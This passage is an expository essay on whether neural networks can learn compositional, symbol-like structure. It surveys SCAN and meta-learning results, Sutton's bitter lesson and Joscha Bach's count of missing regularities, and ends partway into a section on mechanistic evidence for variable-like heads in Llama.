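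About 67% of the sentences that the language model GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether a trained network works by building an internal symbol system.

They also concede that people learn language from far less data. A person needs roughly 10 to 100 million words, while a large language model trains on trillions, and models trained on a human-sized amount are much less capable. People must therefore have helpful inductive biases that standard networks lack. For someone building an AI, this mainly makes training more expensive, as long as enough data exist.

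### SCAN

Early tests of modern networks went badly for this view. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands that a network has to translate into actions. "Jump left" means turning left and then jumping, and "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times over. Lake and Baroni trained 180 designs of recurrent network, which read a command word by word and then produce the actions one at a time. They held back different commands for testing:

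| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need up to 22 actions | All that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

Anyone who knows what "run", "run twice" and "jump" mean can work out "jump twice", but the networks almost never could. They did much better with "turn left" because the action of turning left also appeared in the training answers to other commands, such as "walk left", whereas the jumping action appeared only in the answer to "jump".

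The networks' internal activity fits this explanation. The activity for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to the activity for "look", where 1 means the two point in the same direction. The closest match for "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not represented jumping as the same kind of thing as running, so what it had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to jumping.

The networks may have failed on "jump" because nothing in the training data showed that it was the same kind of word as "run". Lake and Baroni tested this by adding combinations with "jump" to the training data. With eight added, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. So it could learn to use the word, but it needed many examples where a person would need one. Even the networks that did well on "turn left" made strange mistakes. One carried out "jump right and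 turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalization. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes follow-up tests with new arrangements of familiar words, which gave more evidence of systematic behaviour but did not change Lake and Baroni's conclusion. Later systems scored nearly 100%, but according to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), they needed either extra training data or drastic design changes that nobody has shown to work beyond such tests.

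### Practice at combining words

Six years later, Lake and Baroni reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) that an ordinary transformer could learn to combine words systematically if it practised doing so. They used meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small learning problems to get better at solving new ones.

Each problem was a tiny invented language whose words stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. In one, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. The word "blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green.

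In each of 100,000 training problems, the network received some example phrases with their translations, followed by a new phrase to translate. The words and rules changed from one problem to the next, so the network had to work out each word's meaning from the examples rather than memorize that "dax" was red. After training, Lake and Baroni froze its weights and gave it a language it had not seen.

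Twenty-five people learned the same language from 14 examples and were then tested on ten new phrases. They got 80.7% right overall, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any in the examples. The network, with only 1.4 million weights, scored 82.4% and 77.8% respectively. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs made no mistakes.

People's mistakes followed patterns. In about a quarter of them, people gave one circle for every word, as though each word named a colour. The network often made the same mistake, but Lake and Baroni had put errors of this kind into its training data at roughly the human rate. Its human-like mistakes are therefore weaker evidence than its correct answers.

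Meta-learning also solved the problem with "jump". Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of SCAN's words during training, so the network had to look up each meaning in the examples. Its error rate on combinations with "jump" was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer with ordinary training. But the network got every item wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and on new sentence structures in COGS, a test of translating sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when a new problem resembles the practice problems, but does not by itself enable a network to generalize beyond them.

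### How far the skill reaches

In *Human-like systematic generalization*, Lake and Baroni said they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that neural networks cannot explain why thought is systematic. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. They found that 179 of Lake and Baroni's 200 validation problems used a combination of rules that was already in the training data, with different words and colours. Good scores on these problems could therefore come partly from remembering those combinations.

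The network also did badly on some problems, getting only 41%, 52% and 54% of the answers right on the worst three. In one of these, it treated a word for "twice" as "three times", although the examples distinguished the two. Woydt and colleagues argue that a systematic learner's mistakes should follow from a consistent misunderstanding. They recommend training networks to check their inferred rules against the examples and correct them. Some of the mistakes may come from the training, however, because Woydt and colleagues seem to have used the version that learned to make human-like errors.

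Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, avoided this problem by testing a version that had trained only on correct answers. They generated 100 random phrases in the language people had learned and tested each one with every assignment of words to colours. The network always got 51 of the phrases right and always got 25 wrong. On one phrase, its accuracy was 62% when the colour that the examples had shown only by itself was green, and 16% when it was yellow.

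The network also could not learn rules just outside its training. The rules in the practice problems always produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a word meaning "repeat three times" but not one meaning "repeat nine times", or even one that left its input unchanged. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules that produced four circles, it could not reliably learn those rules either, although it had practised on rules with shorter and longer outputs. Nobody has given people these tests, but it is hard to believe that someone who can repeat a colour three times and five times could not learn to repeat it four times.

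Goodale and Mascarenhas add that even a network that behaved perfectly would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to know why all minds are systematic, not just whether a network can be. For building AI, it is enough for the system to handle new combinations reliably, but Lake and Baroni's network does not do that.

Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, offer critics of this kind the general reply that people are imperfect too. Language models, for instance, share people's tendency to let belief interfere with logic. A network that has learned to approximate rules could explain people's lapses as well as their successes. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* gives this idea some support. After meta-learning, its network could handle new combinations of colours and animals. Like people, it did better when the examples came in blocks than when they were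 mixed.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who expects a network to be more systematic than people are, but a poor one to the failures with yellow, because people have no known difficulty of that kind. Those failures, however, came from a very small network with very narrow training. Much larger networks with much broader training are a stronger test of whether learning can supply the structure.

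### Large pretrained models

Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, suggest that training on ordinary text is a kind of meta-learning. For example, a manual may define a new term on its first page and use it on the next, so a model that learns to predict the text gets practice at using new words. But GPT-4, despite its broad training, reached only 58% on Lake and Baroni's invented languages.

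Researchers can measure what is missing more directly with the compositionality gap, which is the share of questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer each of the parts. For example, a model might know who wrote a certain novel and where that writer was born, but fail when asked where the novel's author was born. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found that the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 1 billion weights, to 39% in the largest, which has 405 billion. The largest model did no better than one with 70 billion.

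Reasoning narrowed the gap more than size did. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o, which answers immediately, and 18% for o4-mini, which first works through the problem in writing. For two comparable DeepSeek models, it fell from 41% to 31% with reasoning. Writing out the steps breaks one unfamiliar combination into several familiar questions.

*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why this can work so well. If a task has T steps with D options each, there are D^T possible tasks, or 100,000 for five steps with ten options each. The paper proves that a model can in principle learn all of them by training on a number of tasks only slightly more than proportional to D. In its experiments on parity (deciding whether a count is odd or even), transformers generalized this way only if they wrote out their reasoning. A bad choice of training tasks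 could also prevent this.

Reasoning models can still fall back on what they remember. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) made well-known puzzles trivial, as one could do to a river-crossing puzzle by making the boat big enough for everyone. The best models of mid-2025 solved the original puzzles but often failed the trivial versions, apparently because they remembered the originals. They could solve problems that needed the same logic but were described differently. These models are now well out of date, but the result shows that a system can have the right skill and not use it.

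These results support the view that learning can supply much of the structure, since none of the models had built-in rules for combining ideas. But the models learned to combine ideas less reliably than they learned the ideas themselves.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, used the history of AI to argue for relying on learning. Researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into an AI system, which helps at first. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and hand-built knowledge tends to make a system complicated and less able to benefit from the extra computation. General methods that can use more computation, above all search and learning, eventually outperform the hand-built system.

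Sutton's examples included chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997 and disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On the ARC puzzles, too, general-purpose models have since far overtaken the early programs built from handwritten operations.

Sutton thought that the contents of minds, including what they contain about space, objects and other agents, are too complex for anyone to write down. He therefore argued that researchers should build in only the methods by which a system can discover such things for itself. He did not say that a mind needs no structure.

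The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that human ingenuity had moved into the design of networks. Convolutional networks, which transformed computer vision, have a built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. The transformer is also a human design. Griffiths and colleagues compare its attention mechanism to memory lookup in a conventional computer, which is central to symbolic computing.

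More computation doesn't guarantee the right kind of learning either. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), the accuracy of image networks fell by 27–95% on feature combinations missing from their training data, such as a familiar shape in a new colour. More training data of the same kind did not solve the problem, but more varied combinations helped. The networks that generalized well represented different features along perpendicular directions, much as Smolensky's tensor products keep roles apart. The paper proves that a network with this arrangement needs training on only two combinations per feature to handle all the rest.

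Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, tested the effect of size on a harder task than SCAN. A SCAN command specifies the actions, whereas in much human work people know the goal and have to work out how to reach it. Qi and colleagues gave transformers two grids of digits and asked for a series of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a block, that would turn one grid into the other. They trained each transformer on 30 million examples.

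The largest transformer, with 88 million weights, solved 79.6% of new problems like those in training. It solved 55.3% of problems with more moves that partly cancelled each other out, and only 15.8% of the hardest third. When Qi and colleagues gave it all the moves but the last, it did about as well as on problems like those in training. Size made a large difference, as Sutton would expect, since the smallest transformer solved only 16.1% of the problems with interacting moves. But all these networks are tiny by current standards, so the experiment can't show where the improvement would stop.

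Built-in structure can reduce the data a network needs. According to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), a network made of separate modules can sometimes learn a task from a fixed number of examples, however many inputs the task has, while an undivided network needs more examples as the inputs increase. This works only if the modules match the structure of the task. Someone has to know that structure in advance, which is the kind of knowledge Sutton advises against relying on.

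Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, describe a compromise between building structure in and learning it. They let a language model write short programs that divide a long document into pieces and call a language model again on each piece. The model learns how to divide each task by trial and error. After training only on short tasks, the system could do versions between 2 and 64 times longer. The same model without the programs also improved on the short tasks, but much less of that improvement carried over to the long ones. Each call receives only a short, familiar kind of input, even when the whole task is new.

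The programs have variables and functions, so this system uses symbols that people designed. But programming works for many tasks, unlike a list of facts about chess, so Zhang and colleagues' result is compatible with Sutton's advice. The result also suggests that an explicit mechanism for combining things makes it easier to combine them reliably.

### Turing's standard and the lookup table

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of what they can do. In the imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. What goes on inside the machine does not matter. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (Agüera y Arcas, 2022) quotes the historian Jessica Riskin on one of Turing's reasons, which is that nobody could be certain a machine thinks without being that machine, and nobody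 can be certain that other people think either.

"Human-level" describes what a system can do, so performance is the right test of whether an AI has reached it. It is less clear whether good performance shows that a system is intelligent. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. At each turn, it finds one that begins with everything typed so far and copies out the next line. The machine would pass Turing's test, but the only intelligence involved would belong to the people who wrote the conversations.

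Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if the judge made only 20 remarks and chose each from 1,000 sensible ones, the machine would have to store 10^60 conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Defenders of Turing can therefore say that any real machine that passes a long and varied test must be doing something cleverer than looking up replies in a list. But this defence depends on what is inside the machine, since performance is good evidence of intelligence only because a real machine would need some structure more compact than a list to produce it.

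A test can also be designed to detect a memorized list. Russin and colleagues recount the philosopher Gareth Evans's example of a language whose ten names and ten descriptions combine into 100 sentences. One speaker has memorized the meanings of all 100 sentences, while another knows the meanings of the 20 words and a rule for combining them. Both understand every sentence, so no test on those sentences can distinguish them. But if they then learn a new name from the sentence "Zoe is tall", only the speaker who knows the rule can also understand "Zoe is hungry". The "jump" test in SCAN works the same way.

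Anyone who judges AI by performance alone should therefore insist on tests with new combinations. Human work involves new combinations anyway, since clients, faults and laws keep changing. Passing such tests shows that a system shares structure between cases, but not whether it uses symbols, tensor products or something nobody has thought of.

### Brooks's robots

Brooks had made a more direct case against internal models in the late 1980s. Robots at the time typically built a detailed map of their surroundings, planned a route and then moved, which made them slow and prone to errors when something changed. Brooks built robots at MIT that had no central model. In one of them, Allen, a simple layer of control steered the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The layers ran at the same time, and each connected sensors to movement fairly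 directly. Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's offices.

Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look at a chair doesn't need to remember where the chair is. He also thought that human intelligence depends mostly on perception and movement, which took evolution far longer to produce than reasoning did. He believed researchers could work up to human intelligence by adding layers to simpler systems.

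The robots showed that useful behaviour can require much less representation than researchers had assumed. Systems with world models also use Brooks's point. LeWorldModel, for instance, carries out only a few actions before it looks at the scene again. But the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio objected in 1994 that some problems are "representation-hungry", because they concern things that are absent, imaginary or in the future, which a system can't observe. An accountant preparing next year's budget, for example, can't look up next year's spending. Much of the intellectual work that defines human-level AI is of this kind, so Brooks's approach is a poor model for it.

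### Statistics and understanding

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, argues that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". On this view, concepts are patterns of correlation, association and generalization that a suitable network can learn from any source, including text. He compares language models to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but wrote in detail about colours by drawing on language and associations with things she could touch and smell.

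The essay also describes conversations with LaMDA, a Google language model of the time. When Agüera y Arcas wrote of dropping a bowling ball on a bottle, "and it broke", LaMDA identified "it" as the bottle, and when he wrote of dropping a violin on a bowling ball, it identified the violin. It also correctly answered where a woman would look for her glasses after someone had secretly moved them. A critic might object that the model was only manipulating symbols and had no idea what breaking is. Agüera y Arcas replies that nobody has explained how to tell real understanding from fake, and that until someone does, people should stop talking about the fake kind.

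The conversations are weak evidence, however, because the right answer in both sentences about breaking was the more fragile object. A system could have succeeded just by associating "broke" with bottles and violins. A glass bowling ball and a steel bottle would have made a better test. A model that solves a famous puzzle but fails a trivial version of it also lacks something that a person who understands the puzzle has, and that claim is falsifiable.

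Researchers can also look for the difference inside a network. Hao and Linzen, for example, changed BERT's representation of a singular subject, which caused the model to predict a plural verb. If similar interventions show that a model tracks objects and what happens to them, it is misleading to call the model "just statistics", even though it learned only from statistical patterns in text. Agüera y Arcas would probably welcome such a result, since he suggests that LaMDA forms models of the people it talks to. His claim that statistics can amount to understanding is therefore compatible with the view that understanding requires a world model, as long as the network can learn one.

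## The claim that mental representations must be understood first

Joscha Bach argued in a 2015 conversation with AI Impacts that people have to understand both mental representations and the overall architecture of a mind before they can build human-level AI. This understanding would be unnecessary if training could produce whatever structure a mind needs. Grace (2016) published a short summary of the conversation, *Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI*, after checking with Bach that it was not badly out of date. According to the summary, around 12 to 200 "regularities like backpropagation" remained to be understood. This range is based on "known unknowns and genome complexity", but the summary doesn't show the calculation. A talk Bach gave the same year contains enough information to attempt a reconstruction.

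### Representations and architecture in Bach's sense

In the talk, Bach described mental representations as a series of levels, using music as an example. The lowest level consists of percepts, such as how much energy a sound has at each pitch. Above it are mental simulations, which recreate the sequence of notes and predict what comes next. Concepts are more abstract still, and people can use them to describe a style of music or combine them into new concepts. Language lets people share representations.

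Bach thought that AI had gone through these levels in reverse. It had begun with formal grammars, moved on to spaces of concepts, and was just starting to deal with perception. He expected mental simulation to come next, followed by systems with attention and motivation.

A mind's architecture is how its parts work together. Bach suggested that the brain's cortex consists of small circuits of 100 to 400 neurons that link up like Lego bricks, perform a computation and separate again. He also thought motivation mattered. According to the summary, people are more than reinforcement learning on "computronium" (hypothetical matter that computes as efficiently as possible), because most of the interesting features of human minds come from our primate heritage. In February 2026, he similarly told Jim Rutt in *EP 334 Worldviews* that an organism's particular needs and evolved expectations explain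 its behaviour much better than any single general principle.

That may well be true of people, but human-level AI doesn't need human motives, so only part of what Bach wanted to understand is relevant to it.

### What backpropagation does

Backpropagation is part of how nearly all modern networks learn. It works out how much each weight contributed to an error, so that training can adjust them all at once. Take a network with only two weights, 0.5 and 3, which multiplies its input by both. If the input is 2, the output is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is (3 − 5)² = 4. Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards:

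1. The slope of the error at the output is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, so a small increase in the output reduces the error by about four times that amount.
2. The second weight multiplies a signal of 2 × 0.5 = 1, so its slope is −4 × 1 = −4.
3. The slope at the signal between the two weights is −4 × 3 = −12.
4. The first weight multiplies an input of 2, so its slope is −12 × 2 = −24.

Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.74 and 3.04, the output rises to about 4.5, and the error falls from 4 to about 0.25.

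One could also find the slopes by changing each weight slightly and running the network again, but a network with a billion weights would need a billion runs for every step. Backpropagation finds all the slopes with about as much computation as a few runs.

Backpropagation takes only a few lines to write down, and it is the same whether a network is learning faces or grammar. Bach therefore seems to have meant by "regularity" a short, general rule that makes many abilities possible. However, backpropagation is a rule about learning and doesn't specify what a network will represent. The 12 to 200 regularities presumably include rules about learning and coordination as well as about representation.

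AI researchers also developed backpropagation without first working out how the brain learns. Bach said in his talk that if AI researchers had waited for neuroscience, they would not even have gradient descent. He compared studying the mind through neurons to studying flight by looking at birds through a microscope.

### Reconstructing the count

The "known unknowns" are things that minds do and nobody can explain. Counting them gives a rough minimum, since there may be other problems that nobody has noticed. Bach's theory of the cortex shows how much the count depends on how finely the problems are divided. His circuits need messages for joining a structure and leaving it, for requesting a computation and blocking a conflicting one, for reporting that a result is probably false, probably true or confirmed, and for promising a reward and delivering it. These could count as nine unknowns or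 as one.

The minimum isn't firm either, because a single discovery can solve several problems. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 083*, recorded shortly before the release of GPT-4, Bach was fascinated that learning to continue a text had been enough to solve so many problems that had eluded researchers. He still thought something was missing.

The genome can provide a maximum for how much information evolution built into the brain, because it has to contain nearly all of it. It has about three billion letters, which take up about 750 megabytes at two bits each. Bach estimated that about a tenth of this, or 75 megabytes, controls when genes are active, with an unknown share of that for the brain. He based a very conservative minimum of 500 kilobytes on the genes that are active only or mainly in the brain.

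To turn these sizes into a number of regularities, one has to know how much code each regularity takes:

| Code for the brain | Average size if there are 12 regularities | Average size if there are 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 kilobytes | 42 kilobytes | 2.5 kilobytes |
| 75 megabytes | 6,250 kilobytes | 375 kilobytes |

A simple program for backpropagation might take one kilobyte. If each regularity took that much code, 500 kilobytes would have room for 500 regularities and 75 megabytes for 75,000. Getting down to 200 requires assuming that most of the code is for something else, such as growing neurons and keeping them alive. That is plausible, but it means the upper end of the range depends more on this assumption than on the size of the genome.

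Also, the genome limits only what is built into the learner. Bach guessed that people acquire fewer than five million concepts in a lifetime. If all 75 megabytes were used to store five million concepts, each would get 15 bytes, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning.

A more serious problem is that a short program can be hard to understand. Bach said in the same talk that the basic laws of physics fit on half a page, but nobody can tell from them what the Earth will look like. Similarly, a short genetic program might produce a brain that takes thousands of principles to explain. Genes also work in combination. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) explains that a protein that activates a gene in one type of cell may suppress it in another, depending on which other proteins are present. A hundred such proteins can form 4,950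 pairs, so the length of the code is a poor guide to the number of mechanisms.

The top of Bach's range is nearly 17 times the bottom. If researchers discovered one regularity a year, they would need anywhere from 12 years to two centuries to finish, so the estimate is of little use for forecasting. The range is probably this wide largely because what counts as one regularity has not been settled.

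### Davis's missing ingredients

Ernest Davis made a similar diagnosis, without attempting a count, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019). He named three main obstacles: nobody knew how to give computers a basic commonsense understanding of the world, nobody knew how to represent the meaning of language or of what a computer sees, and there was no good theory of learning.

Davis thought the field was moving in the wrong direction. It relied on end-to-end learning, in which a single network learns to turn raw input into final output, and he did not expect this to solve the problems of meaning and common sense. He wanted researchers to work on those problems directly, and thought solving them would take decades even after the field changed direction. He said he would be surprised if AI reached human level in every area within 50 years.

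The three gaps were real, but Davis was wrong about how much they would limit AI. Language models can now answer many of the commonsense questions that defeated earlier systems, and they learned to mostly in the way he thought would not work. Engineers still haven't written down a general scheme for representing meaning, but they trained networks that developed their own representations, which researchers are now trying to understand. Davis did say that startling progress on understanding would change his forecast, and he named some tests for such progress.

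### Bach's later position

Bach has also become less sure that people have to understand the mind first. In 2024, on Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, he said he still expected human-level AI to use a different algorithm from the transformer. People seem to learn from far less data, and he pointed out that whoever invented the transformer did not use one to think. But he accepted that nobody had proved transformers insufficient, and said he might be wrong.

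He also described how a transformer might become intelligent without anyone understanding the mind. Researchers had found that vision networks with different designs often learn the same features. According to the "universality hypothesis", any sufficiently general learner will arrive at an equivalent internal structure if it has enough data and computing power. Bach reasoned that a network trained long enough to reproduce a person's outputs would have to develop a causal structure similar to the person's.

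The claim that mental representations must be understood first may be too strong, because a machine only needs a structure that works, even if people use a different one. The network that adds hours by moving round a circle, for example, gets the same answers as people in a different way.

Bach has described a principle that brains may need but machines may not. He told Rutt that consciousness might work like the method that keeps the many copies of a cryptocurrency's records consistent. Each of the brain's billions of neurons has only local information, and something has to reconcile it into a single picture of the world. In his view, a self-driving car doesn't need this mechanism because its training makes the parts of its model consistent in another way. In another interview, quoted in *Joscha Bach on Synthetic Intelligence annotated*, he said that machines might never need consciousness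 like ours because they could get the same result by brute force. If other regularities on Bach's list are like this one, an estimate based on the human genome includes things an AI doesn't need.

### Proofs without a theory of the prover

Understanding can't be necessary for producing a mind, because evolution produced human minds without understanding anything. Bach's claim has to be that engineers won't succeed without it. Yet engineers have often built things before anyone could explain how they worked. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824.

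The best evidence that AI can follow the same pattern comes from mathematics. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs settle a question open since the late 1970s by showing that certain formulas cannot be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. Both have versions that a computer can check step by step.

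Other successes had come in October, when OpenAI posted an unreleased model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each.

Nobody had a general theory of how these models represent a mathematical problem, let alone of how mathematicians do. In *Unconscious by default*, the cognitive scientist Steve Fleming (2026) cites the advances in mathematics as a sign that people now live among "alien intelligences", which they still need to understand in psychological and computational terms. Other features of AI systems have also appeared before anyone understood them. In July 2026, Anthropic described an internal workspace in which its model Claude holds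 concepts while reasoning, and Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) notes that nobody had designed it.

Finding new proofs is some of the most demanding intellectual work people do, so these results are strong evidence against the claim that people must understand mental representations before AI can do such work. They are weaker evidence about the full range of human work. A computer can often check whether a proof is right, so a system can practise on huge numbers of problems and learn from what succeeds. It is much harder to check whether someone has handled a difficult client well.

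Bach doesn't regard scientific puzzles as the most interesting test. In a May 2026 interview, Into the Impossible's *The Cognitive Scientist Who Says You Don't Exist*, Brian Keating proposed a test based on discovering new physics. Bach replied that simplifying the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles, might be a puzzle not much harder than Go. He preferred to ask whether a mind can understand its own workings, but he also said that this is slightly beyond people without tools to help them. A machine could therefore fail his test and still be at human level.

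### Has human level arrived?

A defender of Bach can reply that his claim was about human-level AI, which no system has reached. A commentary in Nature, however, argued that language models already have general intelligence when judged by the standard people apply to each other, which is breadth and depth across many fields rather than perfection. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that this argument depends on functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does.

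If the commentary is right, the strict version of Bach's claim is false, since people built human-level AI before they understood mental representations. But the claim is still open if human-level AI must be able to do nearly everything people do at work, which general intelligence in the commentary's sense does not require.

Bach has also named things he thinks are missing. In a debate with Verschure (*Joscha Bach on artificial general intelligence and deep learning*), he argued that deep learning had not solved grounding (connecting representations to what they are about), abduction (finding the best explanation for what one observes) or epistemic autonomy (roughly, working out for oneself what to believe). He told Rutt that a self-driving car, unlike a person, doesn't acquire new skills as it drives.

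Such lists are useful only if they can change. Models that work out the hidden rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 are doing something very like abduction, and they learn a new skill during the game, though their weights stay fixed. If critics drop an item from the list whenever a machine manages it and then say that the remaining items are the ones that require understanding, no result could count against the claim.

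### Knowing how and knowing why

A different reply is that progress came from researchers discovering some of Bach's 12 to 200 regularities, as he predicted. Since 2016 they have found that a network built around attention can learn from enormous amounts of text, that training it to predict the next word gives it a wide range of abilities, and that further training can teach it to reason at length before answering. Each is a general method that many abilities depend on, much like backpropagation.

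The reply is fair, because Bach chose an engineering method as his example. But it changes what "understand" means. Engineers know how to build attention into a network and that it works, but they can't fully explain why it works so well or what a particular network will use it for. If knowing how to use a method is enough, the claim is nearly trivial, since nobody can deliberately build a machine without knowing how to build it. If people also have to know why the method works and what representations it produces, the claim is much more interesting, but the evidence from mathematics counts against it.

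Bach doubts that a complete map of the connections in a brain would be enough to reproduce a mind. Scientists have such a map for a worm with about 300 neurons, but as far as he knew in May 2026, simulations based on it still didn't behave like worms. He suspects that the map leaves out important work done inside neurons and by other cells. His other example is a trained network. Engineers have every weight and can make a perfect copy, but they still can't explain most of what the network does.

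In practice, building and understanding often go together. The *Foundational White Paper* from CIMC, the machine consciousness institute that Bach founded, proposes to study consciousness by describing it formally, implementing it and testing the result. This is a sensible way to learn about minds, but some of the understanding then comes from the building rather than before it.

A weaker version of Bach's claim is easier to defend. Understanding how people learn from so little data could make AI cheaper to train, and perhaps more reliable, even if AI can be built without that understanding.

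### Making the claim testable

To test the stronger claim, researchers would have to agree on what counts as human level before any system reaches it. Someone who accepts the claim would also have to publish a list of the missing regularities and say, for each one, what kinds of work can't be done without it and what would count as understanding it. One reasonable standard for understanding would be being able to predict how a network will represent something before training it, and then confirm the prediction by intervening on the trained network's activity.

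If a system then did the full range of human work while most of the list was still unexplained, the claim would be false. It would gain support if systems kept failing at the kinds of work predicted from the list, despite more data and computing power, and improved once someone understood the missing regularity and built it in. Researchers would have to compare systems of the same size, with and without that regularity, because otherwise the improvement might come from a larger network.

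The count could be tested too, by having two groups list the regularities independently. If one list had 30 regularities, the other had 40, and 12 appeared on both, the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake would give 30 × 40 / 12 = 100. This would probably be too low, because both groups would have read the same research and would tend to think of the same problems. If the groups couldn't agree on which items matched, that would show that the regularities were not yet defined well enough to count.

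## Whether trained networks use variables and roles

Training may already produce some of the structures that Bach thinks people would have to understand first. Variables and roles are a good test case because Fodor and Pylyshyn explained in detail why thought should need them, and researchers have now looked for them inside trained networks.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

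A system behaves systematically if it handles new combinations of familiar parts correctly. It represents things systematically if its internal states for "the octopus ate the fish" and "the fish ate the octopus" share parts that mean the same thing in both. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representation, but most tests of networks measure only behaviour, as Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*.

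Systematic behaviour doesn't establish systematic representation, because there may be an easier way to pass the test. Psychologists have had this problem with animals. In one task, an animal sees a pair of matching shapes and has to choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. Some animals solved it by responding to how much variety each pair contained, although the task seems to require the concept "same".

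Some tests are also easier than they seem. In 1994 Robert Hadley distinguished two kinds of systematicity. Weak systematicity is the ability to understand new sentences in which every word appears in a grammatical position it occupied in training. Strong systematicity extends this to words in positions they never occupied in training. A learner that has met "John" only as an object needs the strong kind to understand "John loves Mary". Hadley thought the strong kind was closest to what people do. It is hard to test in a large language model because nobody knows every position each word occupied in the training text.

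A network's failure on a test can also be misleading. The first networks tested on COGS, a test of translating sentences into logical formulas, did badly on new sentence structures. But when other researchers rewrote the formulas without changing their meaning, for instance by removing irrelevant symbols, the same networks did much better.

A network can have suitable representations without using them. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that learned tasks built from a few hidden variables. Researchers could read the variables from its activity, but the transformer failed on new combinations of them. It succeeded only with an added network that received the variables directly. Researchers therefore have to intervene on a network's internal activity to find out whether it uses roles.

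### One prompt through three stages

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama-3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They used the patterns ABA and ABB, as Marcus had with infants. Each prompt contained two complete examples and a third without its last word:

iac ^ ilege ^ iac

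ptest ^ yi ^ ptest

ks ^ ixe ^

The pattern is ABA, so the right continuation is "ks". Under ABB it would be "ixe". The "words" were random fragments from the model's vocabulary, and no fragment appeared in more than one example, so knowing which words usually go together didn't help. The model was right 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two words in the last line.

Yang and colleagues proposed that three kinds of attention head do the work. For each position in the text, an attention head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at earlier positions, and copies in mostly the values from the positions that match best. On their account, the model completes the prompt as follows:

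1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" match the second "iac" with the first. The value they copy carries little information about the word itself and mostly records its place in the example. The activity at the second "iac" now represents "same as the first word", or role A. The same happens at the second "ptest".
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" at the end of the prompt attend to the last word of each complete example. Both have role A, so these heads predict that the next word will have role A as well.
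3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" use role A to find the word that has this role in the unfinished example. They copy "ks", which becomes the answer.

This resembles how a computer program uses a variable. The role has the same representation whichever word fills it, and the word is stored separately and looked up when needed.

The heads' attention fitted the proposal. The abstraction heads attended from the third word to the first in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. But attention shows only where a head gets its information, not what that information is.

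### Separating the role from the word

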